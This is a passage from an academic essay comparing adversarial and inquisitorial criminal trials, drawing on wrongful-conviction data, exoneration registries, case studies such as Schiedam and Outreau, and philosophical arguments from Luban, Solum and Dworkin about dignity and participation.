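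Some decisions have no opposing side to correct them. In *Zeal Spillovers*, Simon and Melnikoff (2024) found that a partisan role skewed the judgments of people who acted as prosecutors, both when they decided whether to seek an indictment and when they prepared to negotiate a plea. Prosecutors decide alone whether to seek an indictment, and they usually have much more power and information than the defendant in plea negotiations.

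In negotiations, opposite biases can add up instead of canceling. In a third experiment, Engel and Glöckner told 29 students that accurately predicting the court's ruling would help their own side, then had them make plea offers on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, students playing prosecutors would accept no less than 70, and those playing defense lawyers would accept no more than 18. With positions that far apart, most cases would go to trial even if both sides would have gained from a deal.

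If an interview has changed a witness's memory, a second interview with the opposite slant may not restore it. A defense lawyer who presses the barmaid to remember a gentler blow might make her account more accurate, distort it in the other direction, or lead her to say that she no longer knows. A recording of the prosecutor's interview would help more, because the jury could hear who said "smashed" first.

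## Wrongful convictions in adversarial and inquisitorial countries

Experiments can show how a partisan role changes testimony or an expert's score, but not how often real courts convict innocent people. The closest thing to direct evidence of that is the records of people whom courts convicted and later cleared. These records are useful for learning how particular cases went wrong, but they are a poor guide to how many do, or to which kind of court makes fewer mistakes.

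### American exonerations and their causes

The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 3,646 exonerations in the United States from 1989 through 2024. In each, officials cleared a convicted person after new evidence of innocence appeared. The Registry has since raised its total to 3,754 people, who lost an average of about nine years.

Levy (2026), in *April 14*, quotes the Registry's report of 97 exonerations in 2025, the fewest in any of its annual reports since 2013. That number will rise as the Registry learns of more cases. It first counted 147 for 2024 and later found eleven more. False or misleading forensic evidence contributed to 39 of the 97 convictions. Officials committed misconduct in 70 of them, and in 55 they failed to disclose evidence that favored the defense, as Levy reports in *April 29; National Registry* (2026). About a third of the 2024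 cases involved an inadequate legal defense.

These figures fit the formal models, in which an opponent can correct a one-sided case only if he has the evidence and the means to use it. But withheld evidence and weak lawyers may also be common when the defendant is guilty. De Beuf and Otgaar (2026), in *Convicting the Innocent in Belgium*, warn that most of the factors on such lists are correlated with wrongful conviction but have not been shown to cause it. To identify causes, researchers need a comparison group.

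*Predicting Erroneous Convictions* (Gould, Carrano, Leo and Young, 2013) compares 260 innocent Americans who were convicted with 200 "near misses," innocent people who were charged but escaped conviction. Withheld evidence, forensic errors and a weak defense were among the factors that distinguished the first group from the second. False confessions were about equally common in both, which suggests that they get innocent people charged but don't determine whether those people are convicted. The study is some of the best evidence that the defense's access to evidence and the quality of its work affect whether an adversarial court catches a mistake.

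### An error rate for death sentences

Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court put the American error rate at 0.027 percent by dividing the known exonerations by all felony convictions. Nearly all of those exonerations were for murder or rape, but the total also included convictions for felonies such as car theft and tax evasion. About 95 percent of felony convictions come from guilty pleas, which hardly anyone reviews.

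Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, studied a group whose cases lawyers and judges do re-examine, the 7,482 people sentenced to death in American courts between 1973 and 2004. By the end of 2004, 117 of them, or 1.6 percent, had been exonerated or had begun the proceedings that led to exoneration. This share underestimates the rate of false convictions, because some of the prisoners had only just arrived on death row and more than a third had left it for a prison term, usually life. Prisoners who no longer face execution lose most of the legal help and attention their cases had received. They were about one eighth as likely to be exonerated as prisoners who still faced execution.

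Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. Suppose 1,000 people are sentenced to death. Over ten years, 20 of them are exonerated. Another 480 then have their sentences reduced to life, which leaves 500 on death row, and 10 of those are exonerated over the next ten years. A simple count gives 30 out of 1,000, or 3 percent. But people who still faced execution had a 2 percent chance of exoneration in each decade, so the chance for someone who stayed on death row for both decades was 1 − (0.98 × 0.98), or about 4 percent.

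The full method repeats this step at every point when someone wins exoneration. If nᵢ people still face execution just before time i, and dᵢ of them win exoneration then, the estimate is

1 − ∏(1 − dᵢ/nᵢ).

For the real data it came to 4.1 percent after 21.4 years, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 5.2 percent.

The calculation assumes that prisoners who left death row would have been exonerated at the same rate as those who stayed. That is doubtful, because courts are more likely to spare prisoners whose guilt they question, and the people they execute are probably innocent less often. When Gross and colleagues instead assumed that nobody executed would have been exonerated and that those given a lesser sentence would have been exonerated at twice the average rate, the estimate rose slightly, from 4.1 to 4.4 percent. If one in five exonerated prisoners was guilty, the 4.1 percent estimate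 would fall to 3.3 percent. The researchers consider 4.1 percent conservative, since some innocent prisoners stay on death row for decades without anyone proving their innocence.

An error rate of about one in 25 is high for the cases that American courts treat most seriously. Gross and colleagues stress that the rate doesn't apply to burglary or fraud, because police may pursue a case on weaker evidence after a killing. There is also no comparable estimate for Europe, so we can't tell from this rate whether a judge who led the questioning would have made fewer mistakes.

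### What European records contain

*European exonerations* (Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers, 2026) describes the 144 cases in the European Registry of Exonerations (EUREX), which goes back to 1970. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and Spain have the most cases. The exonerated spent an average of six years and five months in prison and were cleared nearly twelve years after conviction.

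De Beuf and Otgaar list how often various factors appear in four registries.

| Factor | Europe | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False confession | 37% | 13% | 20% | 16% |
| False accusation | 32% | 64% | 12% | 19% |
| Mistaken eyewitness | 25% | 27% | 25% | 28% |
| Incorrect forensic science | 25% | 29% | 17% | 35% |
| Official misconduct | 15% | 60% | 29% | 31% |

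Differences between the registries are weak evidence that inquisitorial countries are more prone to extracting false confessions and adversarial ones to hiding evidence. The American and British figures for false accusation differ more than the American and European ones, although the United States and the United Kingdom both have adversarial trials. De Beuf and Otgaar caution against direct comparison because the registries define and code these factors differently. EUREX is also not a purely inquisitorial sample, since Italy changed its code in 1989.

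The criminologists Ronald Huff and Martin Killias edited the main comparative collection, *Wrongful Convictions and Miscarriages of Justice* (2013). It covers other miscarriages of justice as well as the conviction of innocent people (Weathered 2014). One chapter, by the Swiss lawyer Gwladys Gilliéron, compares American plea bargains with European penal orders. In a penal order, a prosecutor or judge sets the punishment from the case file, and the order becomes final unless the defendant objects in time. Killias, Gilliéron and a colleague studied more than 200 convictions that Swiss courts had overturned between 1995 and 2004 and found that most had begun as penal orders.

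*Imprisoned But Innocent* (Leuschner, Rettenberger and Dessecker, 2020) covers Germany from 1990 to 2016 but looks only at people who went to prison. Its total isn't directly comparable with the Swiss one because its cases are serious, while the Swiss total includes many minor ones. The Swiss result is still important because it shows that an inquisitorial country can convict people without any judge questioning a witness, much as an American court does when it accepts a guilty plea.

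### The Schiedam Park murder

In June 2000, a man attacked two children in a park in Schiedam, near Rotterdam. He killed a ten-year-old girl and stabbed her eleven-year-old friend, who survived by pretending to be dead. The boy ran for help to a passing cyclist, Cees B., who called the police. Police later learned that Cees B. had approached another boy for sex, and they arrested him. He confessed under questioning but soon retracted the confession.

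The boy had spoken to Cees B. minutes after the attack without recognizing him as the attacker, and the boy's description of the attacker didn't fit him. None of the DNA from the crime scene matched Cees B. either. The court convicted him in 2001 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison and compulsory psychiatric treatment, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. In 2004, another man confessed, and his DNA matched DNA from the crime scene.

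An official inquiry followed, and it emerged that scientists at the state forensic laboratory had told prosecutors they doubted the case against Cees B., but the judges did not hear about it. Dutch prosecutors, like German ones, are supposed to look for evidence of both guilt and innocence, so they should have caught the error at this point. The judges could have caught it too. They knew about the boy's description and the missing DNA match, and they had the power to call the scientists and ask what the traces meant. But Dutch judges rely heavily on the written file and hear few witnesses in person, so a doubt left out of the file may never reach them.

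### Outreau

In 2001, children in Outreau, a town in northern France, said truthfully that their parents had sexually abused them. Their mother, Myriam Badaoui, then accused many other people, including a priest, a taxi driver and a bailiff. The case went to Fabrice Burgaud, an investigating judge in his first post. In France, such a judge gathers evidence for and against the suspects and decides whether to send them to trial.

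Burgaud had suspects confront Badaoui and two other accusers together, so each accuser could hear and support what the others said. One suspect, Daniel Legrand, tried to expose Badaoui by inventing a story about the murder of a little girl. Badaoui confirmed the story and added details. Police dug for a body and found nothing, but the case against the other suspects continued. Several of them spent years in jail awaiting trial, and one died there.

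Seventeen people stood trial in 2004, and four admitted abuse. The court acquitted seven of the thirteen who denied it and convicted the other six. Badaoui withdrew many of her accusations during that trial but later repeated some of them. At the appeal in 2005, she said the six had done nothing, and the court acquitted them all.

The investigation should have exposed the error when Badaoui confirmed a murder that Legrand had made up. French law also provided checks on Burgaud, since a separate judge decided on detention and a panel of appeal judges reviewed the investigation, but these judges mostly worked from the file he had built. The case fell apart once the accusers had to answer questions in open court. This gives some support to the adversarial faith in live questioning, although in France the presiding judge leads the questioning. France responded in 2007 with a law that lets a suspect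 ask to face each accuser separately. Outreau is weak evidence about the average French case, since investigating judges handle only a few percent of cases.

### Sandra Hemme

In December 1980, Sandra Hemme, a 20-year-old psychiatric patient in Missouri, falsely confessed to murdering a woman in St. Joseph. She pleaded guilty the next year. After an appeals court threw out the plea, a jury convicted her in 1985 after a one-day trial that rested on her confession. She spent more than 43 years in prison, longer than any other exonerated woman in American history.

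The police had evidence against one of their own officers, who had tried to use the victim's credit card, but much of it never reached the defense. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, Hemme's lawyer at the time of her conviction also failed to investigate her history of mental illness, which would have helped show that her confession was false.

An adversarial system relies on the defense to catch this kind of error. Hemme's lawyer needed to find her medical records, and the prosecution needed to hand over the evidence it had. Neither did, so her trial was not a real contest. When she pleaded guilty, there was no trial. A German court would have had to examine her confession even if neither side had asked. But the Dutch judges also had to examine Cees B.'s confession, and they believed it.

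The Canadian law professor Kent Roach argues in *Wrongful Convictions* (2010) that adversarial systems are vulnerable when the defense is weak, when the state withholds evidence, and when innocent people plead guilty. Inquisitorial systems are vulnerable when officials become attached to an early theory and everyone after them trusts their work. Hemme and Outreau fit this division well. The Schiedam case has features of both, because officials held on to their theory and also kept the court from hearing evidence against it. Weigend adds that inquisitorial officials should be careful with confessions because they can't reliably get the truth from someone who doesn't want to tell it. Even torture produced it less often than its users hoped.

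### Why a country with fewer errors can record more exonerations

The American total is 26 times the European one, but we can't use that ratio to rank the two systems. For example, suppose Country A and Country B each convict 10,000 people of serious crimes.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people convicted | 100 | 300 |
| Still in prison when new evidence turns up | 80 | 150 |
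| Find someone to investigate their case | 40 | 30 |
| Persuade a court to reopen it and clear them | 20 | 3 |

Country B makes three times as many mistakes, but Country A records almost seven times as many exonerations. The recorded number is

convictions × error rate × detection rate,

and the detection rate is 20 percent in A and 1 percent in B. Counts can rank countries by error only if we know how their detection rates compare, and nobody does.

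In the United States, detection of wrongful convictions can vary widely even within one legal system. Death sentences made up less than 0.1 percent of prison sentences, but about 12 percent of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012. Gross and colleagues attribute much of this to the extra attention that death penalty cases get. New York Focus (2025) looked at the 17 county prosecutors' offices in New York State with units that review old convictions. Although the same state law applies in all 17 counties, Brooklyn's unit had supported 42 exonerations and nearly half of the units had supported none.

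In Europe too, special review bodies increase the number of wrongful convictions that come to light. England and Wales have had a public commission since the 1990s that investigates possible miscarriages of justice and can send cases back to the appeals court. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* counts 260 convictions that judges overturned after such a referral, more than half of those in the British registry. After the Schiedam case, the Netherlands set up a committee to review closed cases. Its work helped reopen the case of Lucia de Berk, a nurse serving a life sentence for murders that had probably never happened.

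Belgium has no cases in EUREX, while NL Times' *113 innocents wrongly convicted in Europe, totaling over 800 years in jail* (2023) reported twelve from the neighboring Netherlands. De Beuf and Otgaar found 28 Belgian exonerations from 1830 to 1963, and it is hard to believe that the errors then stopped, though some Belgian lawyers and journalists have taken the lack of cases as a sign that their courts don't convict innocent people. Belgium keeps no central record of requests to reopen convictions. Its courts can reopen a conviction only if it contradicts another conviction, if a key witness has since been convicted of perjury, or if something new emerges that would have led to an acquittal or a lesser charge.

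The totals also depend on definitions. According to Maastricht University's *EUREX* page, the registry includes only people convicted by a final judgment. The six people whom the French court convicted in 2004 won their ordinary appeal, so under this rule one of France's best-known judicial failures adds no one to the European count.

Long sentences raise the number of recorded exonerations because they give prisoners more time and more reason to challenge their convictions. European exonerations take twelve years on average, and someone serving a two-year sentence will usually be free long before then. Preserving evidence also raises the number because laboratories can test it later. In Houston, well over a hundred people pleaded guilty to drug possession before the laboratory had tested the substances they were carrying. The laboratory tested them after the pleas and found no illegal drugs.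 A city that canceled testing after each guilty plea could make the same mistakes without recording them.

### Countries that changed their trials

Comparing one country before and after a reform avoids some of these problems. Italy seems a good candidate because of its 1989 code. Weigend explains that a neutral investigation and a trial run by the parties were combined in the hope that each would supply what the other lacked. He fears the opposite, that police and prosecutors will collect one-sided evidence and the defense will be too weak to challenge it.

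A clean before-and-after comparison isn't possible for Italy because its rules kept changing after the reform. In 1992, the Constitutional Court let more statements from the investigation back into trials. In 1999, Parliament amended the constitution to strengthen the accused's right to question accusers. Research on the reform has dealt mostly with how judges applied the new rules, how long cases took and how often defendants chose shortened procedures, none of which measures the accuracy of verdicts. The new code didn't prevent every gross error. Maastricht University's *Innocent citizens behind bars all over Europe* describes the case of a man named Massaro, whom an Italian court convicted of murder in the 1990s based on one recorded phone call. Investigators thought he had told his wife that he had a body, but he was speaking dialect and meant a piece of farm equipment. He spent more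 than 20 years in prison.

Chile made a bigger change between 2000 and 2005, when it introduced public trials with separate prosecutors, defenders and judges, region by region. Under the old procedure, a single judge investigated the case, brought the charges and decided the verdict, mostly on paper. The share of prisoners who had not yet been sentenced fell from about half to about a quarter within a decade. This is an improvement in how the state treats people it has not convicted, but weak evidence about accuracy, because the share can fall when courts jail fewer suspects before trial or convict them faster. The reform also let defendants accept the alleged facts in exchange for a lighter sentence, which gives innocent people a new reason not to contest the charges.

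The most informative study comes from Mexico, which moved from written inquisitorial procedure to adversarial trials at different times in different places. In *Institutionalized Police Brutality* (2020), Beatriz Magaloni and Luis Rodriguez compared prisoners in a large survey by when and where police had arrested them. Those arrested after the new procedure took effect reported less torture. Torture produces false confessions, so the reform probably prevented some wrongful convictions, though the survey couldn't identify which prisoners were innocent. The reform also made it harder to use a confession given without a lawyer present, and a country could adopt that rule and still have judges question witnesses.

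## The argument from dignity, rights and participation

Many people defend the adversarial process because of how it makes a state treat people, not how often its courts get the facts right. Less police torture in Mexico, for example, would be a gain even if every verdict had stayed the same. The rights-protection defense usually combines three claims: people need a loyal advocate to use their legal rights, a court humiliates people when it refuses to hear their story, and a court may not bind people who had no chance to take part in its decision. A court could act on any one of these claims without the others, and they justify different amounts of partisanship.

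### A loyal advocate and the client's other rights

The claim about legal rights is the most practical.

1. People who face a court have legal rights, such as the right to object to improper questions or to keep out evidence that the police obtained illegally.
2. Most people can't use these rights without someone who knows the law.
3. A lawyer whose first loyalty is to the state will not reliably use them against the state.
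4. Therefore people who face a court need a lawyer who is loyal to them.

Freedman endorses the view that counsel is the most precious right, because a person needs it to assert any other. Clarence Gideon, whom Florida tried in 1961 for breaking into a pool hall, is the standard example. He could not afford a lawyer, and the judge would not appoint one. Luban (2005) notes in *Lawyers as Upholders of Human Dignity (When They Aren't Busy Assaulting It)* that Gideon spent most of his time trying to prove that he had not been drunk that night. This was irrelevant to the charge, and he missed the real weaknesses in the state's case. The US Supreme Court later ruled that Florida owed him a lawyer, and a jury acquitted him at a second trial where he had one.

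Freedman's example of disloyalty is a treason trial in communist Bulgaria. The defense lawyer told the court that counsel in a socialist state must help the prosecution find the objective truth, and then ridiculed his client's defense. The state executed the client and later admitted the verdict was wrong. Like Gideon's case, this one is also about accuracy, since a loyal lawyer might have prevented the error.

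The claim about rights has to succeed without support from the truth-finding defense only when the client is guilty. Suppose the police search a burglar's home illegally and find the stolen jewelry. A loyal lawyer asks the court to exclude it, and the burglar may go free. The truth-finding defense can't justify that result, but Freedman's argument can if the law really gives the burglar a right to have the jewelry excluded.

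That condition also limits the argument to loyalty that serves the client's rights, and clients often want more than that. In Spaulding's summary, Luban complains that the adversarial process encourages lawyers to press for advantages their clients are not entitled to, to the detriment of the other side's rights. For example, a defendant has a right to make the state prove its case, but it is hard to name a right that lets him have his lawyer make an honest witness look confused.

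Defenders can reply that nobody knows what a client is entitled to until the court has decided, so a lawyer who held back would be taking over the judge's role. This is a good reply when the facts or the law are in dispute, but not when the lawyer knows that the witness is right.

### Having a story of one's own

The philosopher Alan Donagan offered a different argument, which Luban develops.

1. Refusing even provisionally to treat a person's account of a serious matter as honest fails to respect her dignity, however untrustworthy she has been in the past.
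2. A court that decides a person's case without hearing her account refuses in this way.
3. Many people cannot give an account that a court can use. They may be inarticulate, speak another language, or leave out the facts that matter most because they don't know the law.
4. Therefore the court must let someone speak for them.

Luban compares the advocate to an interpreter. A court that would not try a Portuguese speaker without translation should not try someone who is "legally mute" without a lawyer.

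Luban starts from how people treat each other, to avoid the usual difficulty with arguments from dignity, which is that nobody can say what dignity is. Philosophers have looked for a special property of human beings, such as a soul or free will, but he finds none of their proposals convincing. He argues that some ways of treating people humiliate them, and that one of these is to act as if a person had no point of view worth hearing. He concludes that having dignity in this setting means roughly "having a story of one's own," and that the advocate protects it by sparing the client the humiliation of being ignored.

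Luban accepts that in practice lawyers reshape their clients' stories and that clients mostly care about the result. A lawyer's version may be clearer and more subtle than anything the client could have said and still be the client's story, but if the lawyer embellishes enough, it becomes the lawyer's fiction. He therefore thinks advocates may not knowingly tell a false story, and he largely agrees with Fuller and Randall that advocates should not obscure the true nature of a dispute. He suspects almost every trial lawyer would disagree.

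Luban makes an exception for criminal defense, using an example from the legal scholar William Simon. The police arrest a man who is putting a stolen television into the back seat of his car. He tells them he bought it from a stranger and did not know it was stolen. He does not testify at trial. His lawyer points out to the jury that a man who knew the set was stolen would have hidden it in the trunk. Unlike the jury, the lawyer knows that the man had no key to the trunk.

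Luban defends the lawyer who tells a jury a story of innocence that may be untrue. A criminal conviction condemns a person morally, so the state must presume innocence and prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. He takes this standard to mean that a conviction violates the defendant's dignity whenever someone could construct a good-faith story of innocence from the evidence, even if that story is untrue. The lawyer has to show that such a story exists by telling it, because arguing for reasonable doubt in the abstract rarely persuades a jury.

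*Legal Ethics and Human Dignity*, a review of the book in which Luban reprinted this argument, finds it unpersuasive. The story about the trunk is not the defendant's, since he could not have sworn to it. It is hard to see how making jurors believe something false about a man upholds his dignity. Some American states have let juries convict people of minor crimes without a unanimous vote, which suggests that a conviction that some jurors doubted need not violate a person's dignity. And the jurors, who have dignity too, would feel like dupes if they learned about the key.

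The reviewer is right that Luban has changed the argument. Donagan's principle protects a person's own account, whereas Luban's exception protects people from condemnation on weak evidence. That is a good reason to let the lawyer say that the prosecution has not proved what the man knew when he bought the television. The point about the trunk goes further, because it works only if the jury doesn't know a fact that the lawyer knows. A defender could still justify it as a way to make wrongful convictions rarer, even if wrongful acquittals become more common, but that is an argument about how errors are distributed. Luban does not extend the exception to civil cases, where lawyers also try to confuse judges and juries, because he thinks they can hardly claim to be defending anyone's dignity.

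### Clients who disagree with their lawyers

If dignity means having one's own story heard, a client's own lawyer can violate it in an adversarial court. After a jury convicted David Barnes of robbery, he wanted his court-appointed lawyer to include certain arguments in his appeal. They were not frivolous, but the lawyer thought they would weaken the appeal and left them out. The Supreme Court upheld the lawyer's choice in 1983. Two dissenting justices thought that a defense lawyer should above all serve the client's autonomy and dignity, and Luban agrees with them. The arguments were probably hopeless, but they may have been Barnes's own account of why his conviction was wrong.

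The case of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber," is more disturbing. He killed and maimed people with mail bombs in a campaign against technological society. His lawyers believed that only evidence of mental illness could save his life. He loathed the idea because it would make the manifesto he had killed to get published look like a symptom. According to Luban, the lawyers persuaded him to see a psychiatrist by assuring him they would not use the results to contest his guilt, and then announced at the last minute that they would. Kaczynski wrote to the judge that he would rather die or suffer prolonged torture. He also attempted suicide and asked to represent himself. When the judge refused, he pleaded guilty in return for a life sentence.

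Luban calls Kaczynski an evil man but argues that his lawyers destroyed his dignity. In Luban's view, they wronged him by overriding the commitment that gave his life its meaning, not simply by overriding a choice. Luban rejects the common idea that dignity is the same as autonomy, because people do not choose most of what they care about.

Both cases complicate the contrast between a German court, which must look into a defendant's mental illness even if he objects, and an adversarial court, which supposedly leaves the matter to him. Thibaut and Walker say the parties hold process control, but in American courts the parties' lawyers hold much of it. Someone who values the adversarial process because it lets people run their own cases has reason to want lawyers to obey their clients more than American law requires.

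### A part in the decision

In *Procedural Justice* (2004), the legal philosopher Lawrence Solum asks why someone who has lost a case she should have won should accept the judgment as binding. The judgment's accuracy can't be the reason, since she has good grounds to believe it is wrong. Feeling satisfied with the hearing isn't enough either, since a court could produce that feeling by deceiving her. His answer, which he develops for civil cases, has these steps.

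1. Every affordable procedure makes mistakes, and final judgments bind the people who suffer from them.
2. If a court never gave a person the chance to put forward her evidence and arguments, she can always object that it overlooked something through no fault of hers.
3. If she had that chance, she can't reasonably make this objection, even if she chose not to use it.
4. Therefore a court has legitimate authority over people only if it gives them notice and a meaningful opportunity to be heard.

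Solum supports this with imaginary cases. In one, a secret court convicts people without letting them attend or send in a written statement, and it never makes a mistake. A guilty defendant can't complain that the verdict is wrong, but Solum thinks the procedure is unfair to him. In another, a creditor sues a competent adult, and the court appoints a guardian to conduct the case for her. The guardian does the job well, but the defendant loses and knows the court has made a mistake. Solum thinks she has good reason to deny that the judgment has authority over her. Kaczynski could have made a similar objection about his lawyers.

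Solum denies that the right to take part rests on dignity. If a colleague has a right to attend a meeting, shutting her out insults her, but if she has no such right, she should accept her exclusion gracefully. On this view the insult depends on the right, so it can't explain why the right exists. This is a serious challenge to Luban, who explains dignity through humiliation. But a legal rule can itself be humiliating. Courts in the American South once refused to hear Black witnesses against white defendants, and this degraded the witnesses even though they had no legal right to testify.

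Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, applied the idea of dignity to officials who decide matters such as disability benefits. Cass (1986), *Due Process in the Administrative State*, reviews Mashaw's book of the same name and traces his reasoning. Mashaw first considered judging procedures by tradition, but tradition offers no principle. He then considered judging them by the harm their errors cause, but that requires more information than judges have. He settled on a person's right to legal arrangements that preserve "the preconditions for moral agency and self-respect." A disability claimant who receives a one-line refusal can't tell what would have changed the result or plan what to do next. Accuracy also matters in this theory, because people can't plan their lives around arbitrary decisions.

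Mashaw's theory gives little support for partisan advocacy. It mainly requires that the state not subject one person to another's will, and he thinks voting, negotiation and competent administration can each meet this requirement as well as a trial can. He also admits that claims to respect compete with each other and that judges have no special skill at weighing them.

Two other philosophers tie participation more closely to courts. Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011) that applying a rule to a human being is unlike deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a derelict house, because the person has a view of the matter that the court must consider. Antony Duff, in *Trials and Punishments* (1986), describes a criminal trial as calling a person to answer a charge of wrongdoing. This explains why courts do not try people too ill to understand the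 charge, even if the evidence against them is overwhelming.

Duff's account does not obviously favor the adversarial process. A German trial begins with the judge inviting the defendant to answer, while an American defendant often sits silent on his lawyer's advice. Defendants may stay silent in either country, but an American defendant can more easily go through the whole trial without anyone asking for his side of the story. Luban regards forced self-incrimination as humiliating, but his reviewer suggests that some defendants might take a demand for their testimony as a sign of respect.

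### Whether procedure matters only for its results

Economists and some lawyers reject the whole approach. They argue that a good procedure is one that produces accurate results at a reasonable cost, and that being heard has no further value except to people who enjoy it. Solum discusses two versions of this view.

Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor, observes that people who win rarely complain that they were denied a hearing. He suspects that the losers are really objecting to the result, because they think the judge would have decided differently after hearing them. He asks whether anyone would want to appear before a judge if they knew that nothing they said could affect the decision. If not, participation seems to be valuable only for its effect on results. David Rosenberg, another law professor, applies similar reasoning to lawsuits in which one product has injured thousands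 of people. Deciding all the claims together is cheaper and, he argues, more accurate, so anyone who wants an individual hearing should pay for it.

Solum replies that the hearing Kaplow describes is a sham. A hearing is worth having only if the judge listens and might change her mind, but that doesn't mean its only value is in making her more accurate. Similarly, a vote that officials throw away is worthless, yet people value their votes for more than the chance of deciding an election. Solum adds that Rosenberg assumes what he needs to prove, because measuring a right by what people would pay for it already treats it as a preference.

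A British dispute over a new highway shows that people can get a hearing without being able to contest the evidence behind a decision. The government held public hearings on a road through part of Birmingham, but it did not let opponents challenge the national traffic forecasts that made the road look necessary. It later conceded that the forecasts were wrong because they had ignored rising fuel costs. The Court of Appeal found the hearings unfair, but the House of Lords upheld them, reasoning that local hearings should deal with local questions.

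Solum's replies show that Kaplow and Rosenberg have not disproved the value of participation, but his case for it has a weak point. In the court that never makes a mistake, letting the defendant speak either changes nothing or causes an error. Solum agrees that a hearing which can't change anything is worthless, so he has to say that the defendant has a right to a hearing whose only possible effect is to make the verdict less accurate. He accepts something like this, since he ranks participation above accuracy when the two conflict. Many readers who find the secret court chilling may be reacting to real secret courts, which make many mistakes, and might feel differently if they could believe that this one made none.

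### Bare harm and moral harm

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was more interested in mistaken verdicts than in hearings, but his argument changes what an account based on results has to count. In *A Matter of Principle* (1985), he asks what follows from the right of innocent people not to be convicted. If trials with 25 jurors would be slightly more accurate than trials with 12, does a state that uses 12 to save money wrong everyone it tries?

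Dworkin imagines a society that never knowingly convicts an innocent person but designs its trials by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The analysis counts bare harm, his term for the pain, frustration and lost liberty that a punishment causes whether or not the person deserves it. It leaves out moral harm, the further injury of suffering an injustice, which does not depend on anyone's feelings and occurs even if nobody discovers the mistake. If a state wrongly executes a sick old man for treason, the bare harm may be small because he had little time left, but the moral harm is very great. Dworkin finds the imaginary society inconsistent. It ignores moral harm when it designs its trials, but without moral harm it would have no reason to forbid framing innocent people when that was useful.

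A hypothetical county could pay $2 million a year for defense investigators, who would prevent five wrongful convictions. If officials count only the bare harm of each conviction, at $300,000, the benefit is $1.5 million and they refuse. If they add more than $100,000 per conviction for moral harm, the benefit exceeds the cost and they should pay. Dworkin thinks a state has to give moral harm some independent weight, though he doesn't put a price on it.

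Dworkin argues that people do not have a right to the most accurate trial possible, because a state that accepted such a right could never build a road while another dollar might still improve its courts. People also accept some risk of injustice in their own lives, for example when they trust a friend or sign a contract. He proposes instead that no political decision may deliberately expose some citizens to a much greater risk of moral harm than others. A rule that saves money by accepting some mistakes can be fair if everyone is equally likely to benefit from the savings and to suffer from the mistakes. Applying the rule later to a particular defendant is then also fair, whereas framing someone is unfair because it singles him out.

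This condition matters more for real courts than Dworkin's puzzle about 25 jurors. When the county refuses to pay for investigators, wealthy defendants hire their own, so the added risk of a wrongful conviction falls almost entirely on people who can't afford to, many of whom live where the police make the most arrests. On Dworkin's principle, they can complain that the county has treated them unequally, even if its budget looked efficient. His argument therefore supports equality of arms for defendants, though it would equally support requiring the court to investigate, as in Germany, if that protected poor defendants just as well.

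### Companies, opponents and witnesses

Many parties to civil lawsuits are companies, and a company can't feel humiliated or have a point of view, so Luban's account of dignity doesn't apply to it. A company's employees and owners do have dignity, but a judgment against a large bank does not silence or condemn its shareholders, most of whom will never hear of the case. The claim about legal rights fits companies better. They own property and make contracts, they can speak only through agents, and their rights would be useless if nobody could assert them in court. They can also claim a hearing under Solum's principle, since judgments bind them. These are good reasons to let a bank have a lawyer, but they do not give the lawyer the special moral license that Luban gives to someone defending a person against prison.

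Donagan's principle also protects the dignity of the other people in the courtroom, including the nervous woman in Freedman's robbery case, who testified truthfully that she saw the defendant near the scene. A lawyer who makes her look half blind does to her what the principle forbids the court to do to the defendant. The defendant has more to lose, since he may go to prison and she will go home embarrassed. That justifies hard questions about her eyesight and the street lighting, which treat her account as worth testing, but it is a weaker reason for ridiculing an account that the lawyer knows to be true. Luban quotes the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who said in 1831 that an advocate has no right to do for a client what the client could not in good conscience do for himself.

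A lawsuit can be a way of mistreating an opponent. Freedman describes a restaurant owner who sued a waitress for libel and other wrongs after she helped to organize a union. The owner asked for $500,000 in punitive damages, and he had threatened to "get even" with the workers who picketed his restaurant. An official of the federal labor board found that he had sued in retaliation and that the waitress's statements were true. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the board could not stop a lawsuit that had a reasonable basis, because the Constitution protects the right to petition the courts. Freedman presents the case as a victory for the right to sue, but that right did not protect the waitress's dignity or peace of mind. She was paid by the hour and had to keep defending herself against her employer.

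### What inquisitorial courts already guarantee

A right to take part does not by itself include a right to a partisan advocate. Solum describes the minimum as the right to observe the proceedings, present evidence, make arguments and learn the reasons for the decision. A German court offers all of these, including reasons for the decision, which an American jury does not give.

Defenders of the adversarial process can rightly say that a hearing is worth little to someone who doesn't know what to say, which is why both kinds of system provide lawyers. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Germany and France as well as Britain, gives anyone charged with a crime the right to a lawyer. The state must pay for the lawyer if the defendant can't afford one and the interests of justice require it. The article also gives the defendant the right to examine the witnesses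 against him or have someone else do so, and the European Court of Human Rights interprets it as requiring equality of arms. Courts do not always honor these rights, but the same is true in the United States.

An adversarial court mainly adds the parties' power to keep a subject out of the case when neither side wants to raise it. Luban's concern for the commitments that give a person's life meaning partly supports this power, at least for a defendant who would rather go to prison than have a court examine his mind. The support is weak when a party wants to keep out an inconvenient document, because being heard does not include stopping the court from hearing anything else.

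### A poor defendant and a tenant

Suppose the police arrest a man in a stranger's garage with a bag of tools. He reads poorly and has two convictions for theft. He says that the tools are his and that the garage owner's son borrowed them. The police question him for six hours and ignore his request for a lawyer.

All three claims favor giving him a committed partisan. He needs a lawyer to challenge the use of his statements, which he may not know he can do. His record makes people inclined to dismiss his story, and Donagan wrote his principle for people whom others have reason to distrust. A conviction would bind and condemn him, so he must first have a real chance to answer. His lawyer should look for the owner's son, question the witnesses closely and insist that the state prove its case, even if she suspects that he is lying.

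None of these claims favors a partisan prosecutor. The state has no dignity that a court could injure and no story of its own, and it does not need protection from its own power. Arguments about the defendant's dignity therefore support having a loyal defense lawyer face a prosecutor who must look for evidence on both sides. German law formally provides for this arrangement, which resembles the mixed pairs in Lind and colleagues' experiment. American prosecutors also have a professional duty to seek justice, but the structure of the trial encourages them to seek convictions.

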